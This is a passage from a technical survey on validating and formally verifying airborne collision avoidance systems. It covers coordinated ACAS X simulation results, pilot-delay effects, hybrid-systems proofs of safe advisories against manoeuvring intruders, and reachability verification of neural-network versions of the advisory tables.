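Asmar and Kochenderfer kept the table computed for unequipped intruders and added coordination in flight. Without coordination, the risk ratio between two ACAS X aircraft was 0.0492, above the international target of 0.04 for equipped intruders. Requiring the aircraft to manoeuvre in compatible directions reduced it to 0.0107, still worse than the 0.00881 for two TCAS aircraft.

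Part of the remaining risk arose because the priority aircraft could overrule an intruder that had alerted first. In one encounter, this caused a series of reversals, and the aircraft passed 15 ft apart vertically. Requiring the priority aircraft to accept the direction already chosen increased that separation to 340 ft and reduced the risk ratio over all encounters to 0.00591.

The passive-intruder assumption caused another type of failure. In one encounter, both aircraft received advisories at 26 seconds and the intruder began to comply. Own aircraft's planning model did not account for this, and the tracker had not yet detected the manoeuvre, so the system reversed its advisory twice. The vertical separation was 35 ft. Asmar and Kochenderfer barred the priority aircraft from reversing for 10 seconds after a conflicting message if the intruder was within 200 ft vertically. This rule increased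 the separation to 385 ft. The complete set of rules gave a risk ratio of 0.00326, with alerts in 28.4% of encounters, compared with 53.2% for TCAS.

When an ACAS X aircraft met a TCAS aircraft, the risk ratio was 0.00371 if ACAS X had priority and 0.00290 if TCAS did. Both were well below the risk ratio for two TCAS aircraft, but the alert rate was about the same.

The ban on reversals relies on the other pilot complying, which has been a particular concern since the Überlingen collision of 2002. Asmar and Kochenderfer tested it by making one pilot slow (seven seconds for the first advisory, five for later ones) or completely unresponsive:

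| Pilot behaviour | ACAS X | ACAS X without the ban | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 0.00326 | 0.00591 | 0.00881 |
| Slow pilot in priority aircraft | 0.00743 | 0.0128 | 0.0125 |
| Slow pilot in other aircraft | 0.00795 | 0.0135 | 0.0115 |
| Unresponsive pilot in priority aircraft | 0.0380 | 0.0392 | 0.0743 |
| Unresponsive pilot in other aircraft | 0.0289 | 0.0249 | 0.0514 |

ACAS X had a lower risk ratio than TCAS in every row, but it was more sensitive to delay, even though the ACAS X table already allowed for random delays with means of five and three seconds. An extra two seconds of delay more than doubled its risk ratio and raised that of TCAS by 30% to 40%. The ban helped in every case except the last, where only the priority aircraft manoeuvred and the ban delayed reversals that it needed.

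### Variable pilots with industrial software

The studies so far used research versions of the new logic. Stroeve, Blom and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems*, instead tested industrial software for TCAS II version 7.1 and ACAS Xa. Their agent-based simulator, CAVEAT, models each pilot, sensor and avoidance system separately and lets them interact.

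The pilot model uses 13 response probabilities. For a first advisory, the probability depends on altitude, whether the aircraft is approaching a parallel runway, and whether the advisory reverses the aircraft's vertical rate. The response delay follows a lognormal distribution, and the acceleration tends to increase with the required change in vertical rate. Sensor errors have a constant part and a part that varies over time, with each error related to the one before.

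Stroeve and colleagues simulated two encounters, with the same system in both aircraft. In the more dangerous one, two level aircraft would collide without intervention. A single run without random errors always sends the first aircraft down and the second up. With sensor errors, each direction occurred in about half of 10,000 TCAS runs. The results for this encounter were:

| Conditions | TCAS II: mean vertical separation | TCAS II: NMACs | ACAS Xa: mean vertical separation | ACAS Xa: NMACs |
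|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random variation (one run) | 900 ft | 0 | 1,200 ft | 0 |
| Sensor errors | 783 ft | 0% | 1,061 ft | 0% |
| Sensor errors, variable pilots | 867 ft | 0% | 1,146 ft | 0% |
| As above, with 80% probability of response to each advisory | 963 ft | 0.58% | 1,054 ft | 1.14% |

NMACs occurred only when pilots could ignore advisories. If each pilot independently has an 80% chance of responding, both ignore the first advisory in 4% of runs, so later advisories must have prevented most of the resulting NMACs. ACAS Xa had the larger mean separation but about twice as many NMACs. With 10,000 runs for each system, this difference in NMACs is unlikely to be due to chance. Stroeve and colleagues did not identify the cause, and they warn against general conclusions from so few encounters. The 80% response rate may be optimistic, since they cite an estimate of 56% from recorded advisories.

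Stroeve (2023) notes in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* that operational validation has mainly used deterministic simulation. In another paper, Stroeve extends the criticism to detect-and-avoid systems, for which variation among remote pilots has received little attention in validation.

### More than one intruder

For several intruders, Asmar and Kochenderfer combined the costs from the single-intruder table. In their example, a climb has a cost of 11 for one intruder and 0 for the other, while a descent has costs of 7 and 8. Adding the costs favours the climb (11 against 15), but comparing the worst cases favours the descent (8 against 11). Neither method alerts earlier than the single-intruder policy, although an aircraft between two others may need an earlier alert.

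With the worst-case method, ACAS X had a lower risk ratio than TCAS in simulated three-aircraft encounters. The ratios were 0.104 against 0.130 with two unequipped intruders, 0.0723 against 0.0840 with all three aircraft equipped, and 0.106 against 0.117 with two equipped and one unequipped. In the last case, however, ACAS X induced more NMACs than TCAS (311 per million encounters against 217). Many of these occurred when an advisory against the equipped aircraft sent own aircraft towards the unequipped one. ACAS X often advised levelling off between the two, which would have worked if the third aircraft had also manoeuvred.

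### When the policy changes the intruder

A passive intruder's path has the same probability distribution whatever policy own aircraft uses, so designers can fit that distribution once and test every candidate policy on it. An intruder with TCAS follows a fixed rule, but its path depends on own aircraft's movements and messages. An MDP can represent such an intruder if the state contains everything the rule uses. If the intruder uses the same system as own aircraft, each revision of the policy also changes the intruder's rule, so a model fitted to earlier encounters may no longer apply.

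Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos suggested modelling an equipped intruder as if it would keep following its current advisory, and did not expect the policy to be very sensitive to this choice. The later experiments give some reason to doubt this, because correcting in flight for the assumption that the intruder is passive nearly halved the risk ratio.

A probability bound depends on $\delta$, the share of encounters outside the assumption set. If $\delta$ was measured among aircraft with TCAS, it may change when a new system replaces TCAS. A proof that no NMAC occurs for any intruder path within stated limits still holds when the intruder reacts to own aircraft, as long as its path stays within those limits. If coordination messages can restrict own aircraft's advisories, the proof must also cover every message the intruder might send.

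## Formal proofs, from straight-line to manoeuvring intruders

A proof about every intruder path within stated limits has to handle both advisories that change in discrete steps and aircraft that move continuously. Computer scientists call this combination a hybrid system, and they have developed logics in which one theorem covers every moment of every encounter that fits its assumptions.

Lygeros and Lynch applied the idea to TCAS in 1997. They assumed that one aircraft had an advisory to climb and the other to descend, and proved by hand how much vertical separation would result. The later proofs for ACAS X instead establish when an advisory is safe, and a computer program checks every step.

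### How a hybrid-systems proof works

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, describe an encounter as a short program that repeats three steps any number of times:

1. The system keeps its current advisory or selects a new one. A new advisory must pass a test $L$, which depends only on the present positions and speeds.
2. The pilot selects a vertical acceleration.
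3. Both aircraft move for any length of time, provided that own aircraft either already has the advised vertical rate or accelerates towards it at no less than a minimum $a$.

The theorem has the form

$$L \;\to\; [\,(\text{advise};\ \text{respond};\ \text{move})^*\,]\ \big(|r| > r_p \ \text{ or } \ |h| > h_p\big).$$

Here $r$ is the horizontal distance, $h$ is the intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft, $r_p$ is 500 ft and $h_p$ is 100 ft. The star means "repeated any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula means that if $L$ holds at the start, no choice of permitted advisories and accelerations leads to an NMAC.

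The proof shows by induction that $L$ rules out an NMAC now, and that if $L$ holds at one moment, it still holds after any further permitted motion. Checking that $L$ holds in the present state is therefore enough to rule out an NMAC on all of the infinitely many permitted future paths. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checked the proof with symbols in place of numbers, so the result also applies to later versions of ACAS X with different advisories or pilot responses.

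In this model, the intruder's vertical rate and the relative horizontal velocity are constant. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions weaken the guarantee.

### Deriving the safe region

The test $L$ defines the safe region of an advisory. To derive it, take coordinates in which the intruder stands still. Let $v$ be own aircraft's vertical rate minus the intruder's, and let $v_{lo}$ be the advised rate minus the intruder's. For a climb advisory with $v \le v_{lo}$, a pilot who does the minimum accelerates at $a$ until reaching $v_{lo}$ and then holds that rate. After $t$ seconds own aircraft has gained

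$$h_n(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{if } t < (v_{lo}-v)/a, \\[4pt] v_{lo}\,t - \dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards.} \end{cases}$$

A climb advisory sets only a minimum, so a pilot who complies may climb faster but never falls below this path. An intruder that stays more than 100 ft below the path is therefore safe from every response that complies. It needs that separation only while the aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally, which at closing speed $r_v$ lasts from $t_1 = (r-r_p)/r_v$ (or from now, if that time has passed) to $t_2 = (r+r_p)/r_v$. The safe region for the climb is

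$$h < \min_{t_1 \le t \le t_2} h_n(t) - h_p.$$

The path curves upwards, so its lowest point in this interval is at $t_1$ if own aircraft is already rising relative to the intruder at that time, at $t_2$ if it is still sinking then, and at the turning point if that lies in between. Jeannin and colleagues wrote each case as an inequality that a computer can evaluate quickly. They proved that these inequalities are equivalent to the original condition, which covers all times at once and is easier to use in a proof. The same argument applies to a descent advisory, with the vertical directions reversed.

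If the intruder will pass own aircraft at a horizontal distance $n$, its path through the 500 ft circle is shorter. The same formulas apply, with $r_p$ replaced by $\sqrt{r_p^2 - n^2}$ and $r$ measured along the direction of relative motion. If $n$ exceeds 500 ft, no NMAC is possible.

For example, if two aircraft in level flight will be within 500 ft horizontally in 20 seconds, an immediate 1,500 ft/min climb at 0.25 g gains about 461 ft in that time. The climb advisory is provably safe against any intruder that is below own aircraft or less than 361 ft above it.

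A delay in the response shrinks this region. If own aircraft stays level for five seconds and then climbs, the limit of 361 ft falls to about 236 ft. Jeannin and colleagues also allow the pilot to accelerate up or down during the delay, at up to $a_d$, so the worst case is a pilot who first accelerates away from the advised direction. If the pilot accelerates downwards at 0.5 g for those five seconds, own aircraft loses 201 ft and ends up descending at more than 4,800 ft/min. After 20 seconds it is still 517 ft below its starting altitude, and the climb is provably safe only against intruders more than 617 ft below. Jeannin and colleagues use 0.5 g as a typical value for $a_d$ but concede that such a response may be unrealistic.

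### Advisories that the system can correct later

Under the region above, an advisory must be safe even if the system never changes it. ACAS X developers told Jeannin and colleagues that this was too strict. The system often begins with a mild advisory, such as "do not climb", and issues a stronger one only if the danger grows. On its own, the mild advisory fails the test, although it may be a reasonable first step.

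Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a safeable advisory as one that is safe or that later advisories can still make safe. Suppose the pilot follows a climb advisory until time $\varepsilon$. The lowest path that complies uses the minimum acceleration, while the highest uses an assumed maximum acceleration and climb rate, typically 0.5 g and 10,000 ft/min. The advisory is safeable if the intruder is below the lowest path and the strongest available climb would keep own aircraft above it after $\varepsilon$, or if the intruder is above the highest path and the strongest descent would keep own aircraft below it.

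These conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. An advisory that fails them may still be safe, because the analysis fixes the follow-up advisory at the start, while ACAS X chooses it after seeing how the pilot responded.

### Comparing the regions with the ACAS X table

ACAS X's table is too large to include in such a proof, since it divides a five-dimensional space into more than 29 million interpolation regions. Jeannin and colleagues instead proved certain regions safe independently of the table, then checked whether the table's advice fell inside them.

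Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues first tested the July 2014 table on 4,461,600 head-on states with no active advisory, assuming that the pilot responds immediately. The table's choice failed the safe-region test in 44,306 of these states, about 1%. In 11,524 of the failures, no advisory could have passed because the intruder was already too close. A different advisory would have passed in the other 32,782.

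The next comparison used a later version and covered all 648 billion states in its table. It took about eight days on ten 48-core machines. Jeannin and colleagues repeated the check for 16 combinations of delay and acceleration limits. They counted a state as a counterexample only if the table's advisory failed and another passed. When every advisory had to be safe by itself, they found between 14.8 and 15.5 billion counterexamples among about 196 billion states in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". When later corrections were allowed, between 32 million and 899 million remained, at most 0.14% of the whole table.

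The number of counterexamples is a poor measure of danger. When the pilot had almost no freedom to deviate, increasing the delay from zero to five seconds reduced the safeable counterexamples from 266 million to 32 million, but the number of states in which no advisory passed rose from 11.0 billion to 11.6 billion. Many of these states stopped counting as counterexamples because the longer delay had removed the safe alternative.

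In a typical counterexample to the single-advisory test, own aircraft is climbing at 1,980 ft/min. The intruder is 600 ft higher, descending at 1,500 ft/min, and 4,000 ft ahead with a closing speed of 200 ft/s. If neither changed course, they would pass through the same altitude after about ten seconds, while still 1,900 ft apart horizontally. At closest approach they would be 560 ft apart vertically. The table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who complies at once levels off 68 ft higher, and the intruder descends to within 32 ft of that altitude.

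This NMAC depends on the intruder continuing to descend. If the intruder levelled off at once at 0.25 g, it would settle about 561 ft above own aircraft's starting altitude. Continuing the climb would then cause an NMAC, while "do not climb" would leave 493 ft between the aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues note that an aircraft with a high vertical rate may be more likely to level off than to continue.

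According to Jeannin and colleagues, the ACAS X team had independently found this behaviour in simulation and was correcting it in a later revision. Not every counterexample led to a correction. When they ran many of the single-advisory cases through the full system, later advisories resolved the conflict. The developers accepted some of the others because doing so meant fewer alerts.

The safeable counterexamples are more serious because, under the model's assumptions, no later advisory is guaranteed to correct them. In one, own aircraft is descending at 2,000 ft/min and the intruder, 300 ft above, is descending at 3,000 ft/min. The closing speed is only 90 ft/s, so the aircraft remain in horizontal conflict for seven seconds. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. Even the strongest descent, 2,500 ft/min, is slower than the intruder's, and if it starts after seven seconds, the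 gap falls below 100 ft before the horizontal conflict ends. "Do not descend" or a climb would have allowed a safe sequence. Jeannin and colleagues turned such cases into short test encounters for the developers.

Even with the theorem, the comparison assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft and checks only the states stored in the table, although ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call it a thorough test of the table, not a verification. When checking a neural network, Julian and colleagues later replaced the curved boundaries of the safeable regions with straight lines so that a verification tool could also search between stored points.

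### The intruder as an independent player

The descending intruder in the "do not climb" example had no choice about its path. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, give it one by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. In each round:

1. The system issues an advisory that passes the safe-region test.
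2. Own aircraft's pilot selects a vertical acceleration, within the limits of the aircraft.
3. The intruder selects its own vertical acceleration, between $-c$ and $c$.
4. The aircraft move, and the intruder may change its acceleration again and again before own aircraft's pilot chooses anew.

This order favours the intruder. Cleaveland and colleagues chose it because ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. The theorem covers every advisory that passes the test and every sequence of intruder moves. For own aircraft, however, it proves only that the pilot has a winning strategy, a rule for choosing accelerations that always prevents an NMAC. The earlier theorem was stronger in this respect because it covered every response that complied with the advisory.

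For an intruder that manoeuvres vertically, the strategy is to accelerate at $a + c$ until own aircraft reaches the advised rate relative to the intruder, then at $c$. Whatever the intruder does, the relative acceleration is at least $a$ in the first phase and never negative in the second. The relative motion is therefore no worse than against an intruder that never manoeuvres, and the formula for the safe region stays the same.

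The winning strategy requires more aggressive flying. If $c$ is 1 ft/s² and the target is a relative climb of 1,500 ft/min from level flight, own aircraft will be climbing at 2,700 ft/min after 20 seconds, which is faster than ACAS X's strongest advisory requires. A pilot who holds a steady 1,500 ft/min complies with a "climb" advisory but does not follow the winning strategy, so the earlier comparison with the table does not carry over to manoeuvring intruders. Cleaveland and colleagues did not make a new one.

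In another model, the intruder can change the horizontal closing speed at any time to any value between zero and a limit $v_{max}$, but it cannot turn around and chase the own aircraft. It can arrive at any time after $(r - r_p)/v_{max}$ and then stay close, so the advisory has to provide vertical separation by that time and maintain it indefinitely. This resembles the worst case in Julian and colleagues' analysis of VerticalCAS.

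### Three classes of theorem

Cleaveland and colleagues proved seven theorems in three classes:

| Class | What the intruder may do | Guarantee | Notable assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One advisory, unlimited time | Fly straight; accelerate vertically up to $c$; or vary the closing speed | No NMAC at any time | Pilot can accelerate at $a + c$ in the vertical case; no limit on own aircraft's vertical rate |
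| Bounded time | Fly straight; or accelerate vertically up to $c$ | No NMAC for $\varepsilon$ seconds | Pilot adjusts as soon as the relative vertical rate leaves the advised range |
| Several advisories | Fly straight; or accelerate vertically up to $c$ | No NMAC at any time, with a suitable follow-up always available | As for bounded time, plus a follow-up advisory at whatever rate is needed |

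A bounded-time guarantee is of little use to a pilot, because there may be no safe advisory when the time runs out. The theorems about several advisories build on it by also requiring that a safe follow-up exist at time $\varepsilon$. The definition does not limit the follow-up to the rates that ACAS X can advise, although the earlier analysis used the strongest rate available.

None of the seven theorems allows the intruder to manoeuvre both vertically and horizontally in the same encounter, so none covers an intruder that turns while levelling off. Their safe regions also do not account for pilot delay.

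The simplest of the seven proofs had 163 steps and took 18 seconds to check, while the proof for several advisories and a vertically manoeuvring intruder had 2,782 steps and took about 23 minutes. To keep the arithmetic manageable, Cleaveland and colleagues used relative vertical rates instead of a separate rate for each aircraft, so the models have no variable for the intruder's own vertical rate and cannot limit it.

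### Why the intruder needs a limit

An intruder that can accelerate harder than own aircraft can defeat any escape manoeuvre, because it can respond to each climb or descent by steering back to the same altitude. No avoidance logic can guarantee separation from such an intruder, so a safety theorem that puts no bound on the intruder's manoeuvres would be false.

A pilot delay makes the problem worse even when the intruder is no more agile than own aircraft. In five seconds, an intruder accelerating at 0.25 g moves about 100 ft, which is the vertical threshold for an NMAC.

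Cleaveland and colleagues suggest taking $c$ from the intruder's aircraft type. But the theorem for several advisories also requires

$$a_{up} > a + 2c,$$

where $a_{up}$ is the largest acceleration that own aircraft's pilot may use while following an advisory. With the usual values of 0.5 g for $a_{up}$ and 0.25 g for $a$, the bound $c$ must be below 0.125 g, or about 4 ft/s². The ordinary level-off in the earlier example used 0.25 g, twice as much. So with these values the most general of the vertical theorems still excludes a manoeuvre that climbing aircraft make routinely.

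The bound on the intruder's acceleration can vary between encounters. In the models for bounded time and several advisories, own aircraft's pilot first estimates how hard the intruder will accelerate. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest that the two aircraft could agree on this figure or own aircraft could announce it as a requirement. If the intruder exceeds the estimate, own aircraft has to revise it and choose an advisory again.

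### A climb from equal altitude

The effect of $c$ is easiest to see with a fixed pilot response. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude when own aircraft receives a "climb" advisory. The pilot flies level for five seconds, accelerates upwards at 0.25 g to 1,500 ft/min and then holds that rate. The acceleration takes 3.1 seconds and gains 39 ft. From then on, own aircraft's height above its starting altitude, in feet, is

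$$25(t-5) - 39 = 25t - 164.$$

Against an intruder that stays level, the separation reaches 100 ft after 10.6 seconds. Now let the intruder accelerate upwards at $c$ from the moment of the advisory. It rises $\tfrac{1}{2}ct^2$, so the separation reaches 100 ft when

$$25t - 164 - \tfrac{1}{2}ct^2 = 100.$$

For $c = 1$ ft/s², the solution is 15.1 seconds. Own aircraft is at first below the intruder and climbs through its altitude after 7.7 seconds. The separation peaks at about 149 ft after 25 seconds, when both aircraft are climbing at 1,500 ft/min. It then shrinks, and after 35 seconds it is below 100 ft again. The equation has no solution if

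$$c > \frac{25^2}{2 \times 264} \approx 1.18 \text{ ft/s}^2,$$

so against a harder acceleration this advisory never achieves 100 ft. Without the five-second delay, the limit would be about 2.25 ft/s².

A descent would have reached 100 ft of separation in nine seconds against the intruder that accelerates upwards at 1 ft/s². But the system cannot know which way the intruder will go, and the worst case for a descent is an intruder that accelerates downwards.

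Two changes to the assumptions alter the result. One is a limit on the intruder's vertical rate, here 1,000 ft/min. The other is a stronger advisory. In the last column below, the system asks for 2,500 ft/min after seven seconds, and the pilot responds three seconds later at one third g. The entries are the seconds until the separation reaches 100 ft:

| Intruder's acceleration | Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Same climb, intruder limited to 1,000 ft/min | Climb strengthened to 2,500 ft/min |
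|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 ft/s² | 12.0 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| 1 ft/s² | 15.1 | 15.1 | 12.5 |
| 1.5 ft/s² | never | 20.6 | 14.4 |
| 2 ft/s² | never | 23.3 | never |
| 8 ft/s² (0.25 g) | never | 29.6 | never |

Strengthening the advisory raises the threshold for the intruder's acceleration to about 1.96 ft/s². Capping the intruder's vertical rate below own aircraft's 1,500 ft/min has a larger effect, because own aircraft then eventually pulls away, however hard the intruder accelerates at first. A cap of exactly 1,500 ft/min leaves the threshold at 1.18 ft/s².

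### The price of a larger assumption set

At a closing speed of 480 knots, the level intruder in this example must be at least 1.5 nautical miles away when the climb advisory appears, and the intruder that may accelerate at 1 ft/s² must be at least 2.1. States between these distances are in the safe region only for the smaller assumption set. A system that must guarantee safety for the larger set has to alert about 4.5 seconds earlier, use stronger advisories or rely on a pilot who flies more aggressively, as in the winning strategy. Earlier alerts are more often unnecessary.

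Slow encounters are harder. Against an intruder accelerating at 1 ft/s², the separation exceeds 100 ft for only about 20 seconds. If the closing speed is below 30 knots, the aircraft stay within 500 ft horizontally for longer than that, so this single advisory is not sufficient at any alert time.

A single bound on acceleration is also a crude description of how aircraft fly. Allowing for a 0.25 g level-off requires $c$ to be about 8 ft/s², but the assumption set then also includes an intruder that accelerates at 0.25 g indefinitely. After 20 seconds, its vertical rate would have changed by more than 9,600 ft/min. The proof then has to cover manoeuvres that no airliner could sustain in order to include one that lasts four seconds. A limit on the vertical rate would exclude most of these unsustainable manoeuvres.

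Describing the intruder's manoeuvres in more detail also narrows the set of altitudes it could reach. In 2017, Kouskoulas and colleagues published a formally verified test for accelerating aircraft, which Cleaveland and colleagues describe. The test takes a timed sequence of manoeuvres for each aircraft, calculates every altitude the aircraft could reach during that sequence, and determines whether an NMAC is possible. It can represent an intruder that climbs, levels off and stays level, without also allowing one that accelerates indefinitely. But it needs the whole sequence in advance, and ACAS X does not have that information.

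## Reachability analysis of tables and neural networks

The proofs in the previous section establish when an advisory is safe. In flight, however, the equipment takes its advice from a table or from a neural network that imitates it. Researchers use the word "verification" for three different claims about such a network:

- A property claim is about single outputs. For every input in a stated range, the output meets a stated condition, such as "the preferred advisory is a strong right turn".
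- An agreement claim compares the network with the table. Both select the same advisory wherever the analysis has compared them.
- A closed-loop claim is about whole encounters. From any permitted starting state, the network and the two aircraft together never reach an NMAC.

Only the closed-loop claim depends on how the intruder moves after the advisory.

### Properties of single outputs

Reluplex, a verification program published in 2017, made it possible to prove properties of neural networks of a useful size. Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive value, the network is a linear function. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard technique for linear constraints, to handle the switching. It searches systematically for an input that violates the property, and if the search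 ends without finding one, the property holds.

The Reluplex developers tested ten properties on 45 neural networks that compress an early ACAS Xu table. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues summarise the properties in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*. Property 5 requires a strong right turn when the intruder is 250 to 500 ft away on the left and the aircraft have already lost vertical separation. That encounter is by definition a near mid-air collision (NMAC) before the network responds.

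Property 3 requires that the network not select "clear of conflict" when two aircraft approach head-on, each at 960 ft/s or more, and are at most 1,800 ft apart. The aircraft meet in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn of 3°/s moves own aircraft about 22 ft sideways. Unless the aircraft are vertically separated, an NMAC can therefore follow even if the network satisfies the property. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks.

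The properties remain a standard test for verification software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the 45 networks and ten properties among the regular benchmarks, with 186 problems and a total time limit of six hours. The 2026 competition also introduced a specification format that can relate several networks, or several evaluations of one network, in a single property. Such a property could in principle include a few seconds of aircraft motion, but the ten ACAS Xu properties describe no motion.

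### Agreement with the table

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) makes an agreement claim about HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the open-source systems described earlier. A safety net is a neural network combined with a small table of corrections. After training, a program runs the network at every grid point of the original table and stores each point where the network selects the wrong advisory. In flight, the equipment checks whether the current state is among the stored points and uses the network only if it finds no match.

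The combination therefore agrees with the table at all 2.2 million grid points of HorizontalCAS and all 36.5 million of VerticalCAS, however inaccurate the network is. A more accurate network only reduces the number of corrections. In the best designs, the network alone was right at at least 97% of the points. The combined system was almost three orders of magnitude smaller than the table for HorizontalCAS and more than one order of magnitude smaller for VerticalCAS.

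Christensen and colleagues describe the result as provably correct, by which they mean identical to the table. The construction does not test the table itself, so an exact copy of the ACAS X table would repeat every counterexample that Jeannin and colleagues found in it. HorizontalCAS is open to a more specific doubt because the version that Christensen and colleagues used fixes both aircraft at 200 ft/s, and Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove closed-loop safety when the speeds were equal.

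The claim is also limited to grid points. An earlier safety-net study of the horizontal part of ACAS Xu proved agreement over whole boxes of states, but only for $\tau = 0$ and one pair of speeds. The 2026 study covers all values of $\tau$ but checks individual points, and the altitudes in the VerticalCAS grid are 250 ft apart on average. Whether the agreement extends to states between grid points depends on how the equipment rounds a measured state.

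Christensen and colleagues also found that networks usually compress better if they learn only which advisory is best, without the score of each advisory. Leaving out the scores makes no difference at a grid point with a single intruder. But ACAS X combines the scores of all advisories when there are several intruders, so Julian and Kochenderfer trained their networks to reproduce the scores.

In 2020, Irfan, Julian and colleagues reported another agreement test in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. They trained 50 networks on an early prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, and the networks matched the table in 94.4% of its states. They then grouped neighbouring states with the same advisory into boxes and used a verification program to check whether the network gave that advisory throughout each box. In a sample of about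 1% of the boxes, the networks agreed with the table over 97.7% of the volume on average, but one network agreed over only 67%. The boxes leave out the borders between advisories, where disagreement is most likely.

### From cells to a closed-loop proof

A closed-loop claim needs a way to follow infinitely many encounters at once. The method that Julian and Kochenderfer published in 2019 has four steps:

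1. Divide the states into small boxes, called cells. For VerticalCAS, the cells are narrowest where the altitude difference is small.
2. Find every advisory that the network could give in each cell. The program ReluVal answers this question by bounding the network's outputs over the whole cell. The analysis then assumes that the network may give any of those advisories anywhere in the cell.
3. For each cell and advisory, calculate bounds on the state one second later, and mark every cell that overlaps the result as reachable.
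4. Start from all cells with the largest tau and repeat step 3 second by second. Each second, add the cells at the edge of the sensing range, because an intruder may appear there late.

Once tau reaches zero, the aircraft may stay horizontally close for any length of time, so the repetition continues. If the repetition marks a cell that contains an NMAC as reachable, the proof fails. If the set of reachable cells stops changing and contains no NMAC, none can become reachable later, so the guarantee holds for all time.

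Sampling cannot replace ReluVal in step 2, because a proof must cover every possible action and sampling can miss some. In an earlier paper, *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) tried 100 random points per cell on a simpler control problem and found all but one of 344,127 possible actions.

For step 3, let $h$ be the intruder's relative altitude in feet, $v$ own aircraft's vertical rate in ft/s and $a$ its acceleration in ft/s². Against a level intruder, the state one second later is

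$$h' = h - v - \tfrac{1}{2}a, \qquad v' = v + a.$$

The program substitutes the extreme values of $h$, $v$ and $a$ to bound $h'$ and $v'$ above and below. It also uses the combination $2h' + v' = 2h - v$, which does not depend on the acceleration. This excludes some pairs of altitude and vertical rate that the separate bounds would allow but that no single acceleration can produce.

Working with boxes adds states that the aircraft cannot reach, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in one cell the intruder is 200 to 210 ft below, own aircraft is climbing at 0 to 2 ft/s, and the network can only advise a climb, which the pilot flies at 12.2 ft/s². One second later the intruder is between 206.1 and 218.1 ft below. If the cells are 10 ft high, the program has to mark both the 200 to 210 ft cell and the 210 to 220 ft cell. The next step therefore includes an intruder only 200 ft below, although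 the true separation is at least 206.1 ft.

This enlargement, called over-approximation, can only add states, so a proof still holds for the real network under the assumed motion.

### Vertical advisories against a level intruder

A reachability proof fails if an NMAC is possible, however improbable, so Julian and Kochenderfer could not start with the planning model's acceleration ranges. They instead started with a pilot who responds at one exact acceleration, then widened the range by $\delta$ in both directions. They assumed throughout that the intruder flew level.

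| $\delta$ (ft/s²) | Pilot's acceleration after a first climb advisory (ft/s²) | Least vertical separation at $\tau = 0$ | Least separation once the reachable set has settled | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 390 ft | 530 ft | Yes |
| 1 | 11.2 to 13.2 | 375 ft | 530 ft | Yes |
| 2 | 10.2 to 14.2 | 215 ft | 510 ft | Yes |
| 3 | 9.2 to 15.2 | 200 ft | 510 ft | Yes |
| 4 | 8.2 to 16.2 | 113 ft | 420 ft | Yes |
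| 5 | 7.2 to 17.2 | 101 ft | 420 ft | Yes |
| 6 | 6.2 to 18.2 | 12 ft | – | No |

The range includes the standard pilot response of 0.25 g (8.05 ft/s²) only when $\delta$ is at least about 4.2. Only one setting that includes this response has a proof, and it leaves a margin of 1 ft over the NMAC threshold. In that setting, a pilot with no advisory may accelerate at up to 8 ft/s², compared with 10.7 ft/s² in the planning model.

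In the earlier paper, the proof held when pilots followed first advisories at between a quarter and a third of g, but failed when they could accelerate at up to half of g (16.1 ft/s²). The later analysis used a finer grid and larger networks, and its proof succeeded even though it allowed 17.2 ft/s². The two set-ups differ in other ways too, but the highest acceleration at which the proof succeeds evidently depends on more than the pilot.

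Pilot delay is harder to accommodate. Julian and Kochenderfer modelled a delay of up to three seconds by letting the pilot follow any advisory from that period. Even with $\delta = 0$, NMACs became reachable. This can happen when own aircraft is slightly below the intruder and the network advises a descent while the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb. Own aircraft passes through the intruder's altitude, and the network now advises a climb. By then the pilot has started to follow the descent advisory, and the cycle repeats.

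Blocking every reversal after the first restored the proof. This is safe here because the intruder is level and one change of direction is enough. A second reversal may be necessary against an intruder that manoeuvres. Julian and Kochenderfer did not report a proof that combines a delay with a wider range of accelerations, and the five-second delay of the standard pilot model is outside the range they tested.

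### Turn advisories and a turning intruder

The analysis of HorizontalCAS allows the intruder to turn. It required 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion queries to ReluVal. Assuming that the intruder does not turn and the pilot turns at exactly the advised rate, Julian and Kochenderfer proved a horizontal separation of at least 1,046 ft. The set of reachable cells stopped changing 115 seconds after $\tau = 0$.

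Slightly widening the range of turn rates made an NMAC reachable. Lowering the penalty for an alert then produced new networks that alert more often, and these were proved safe when each aircraft's turn rate may deviate by up to 0.2°/s. The planning model allows the intruder five times as much, 1°/s in either direction. But the proof covers an intruder that keeps turning at a constant rate for the whole encounter, which the planning model's white noise practically rules out. In 80 seconds at 0.2°/s, the intruder's heading changes by 16°.

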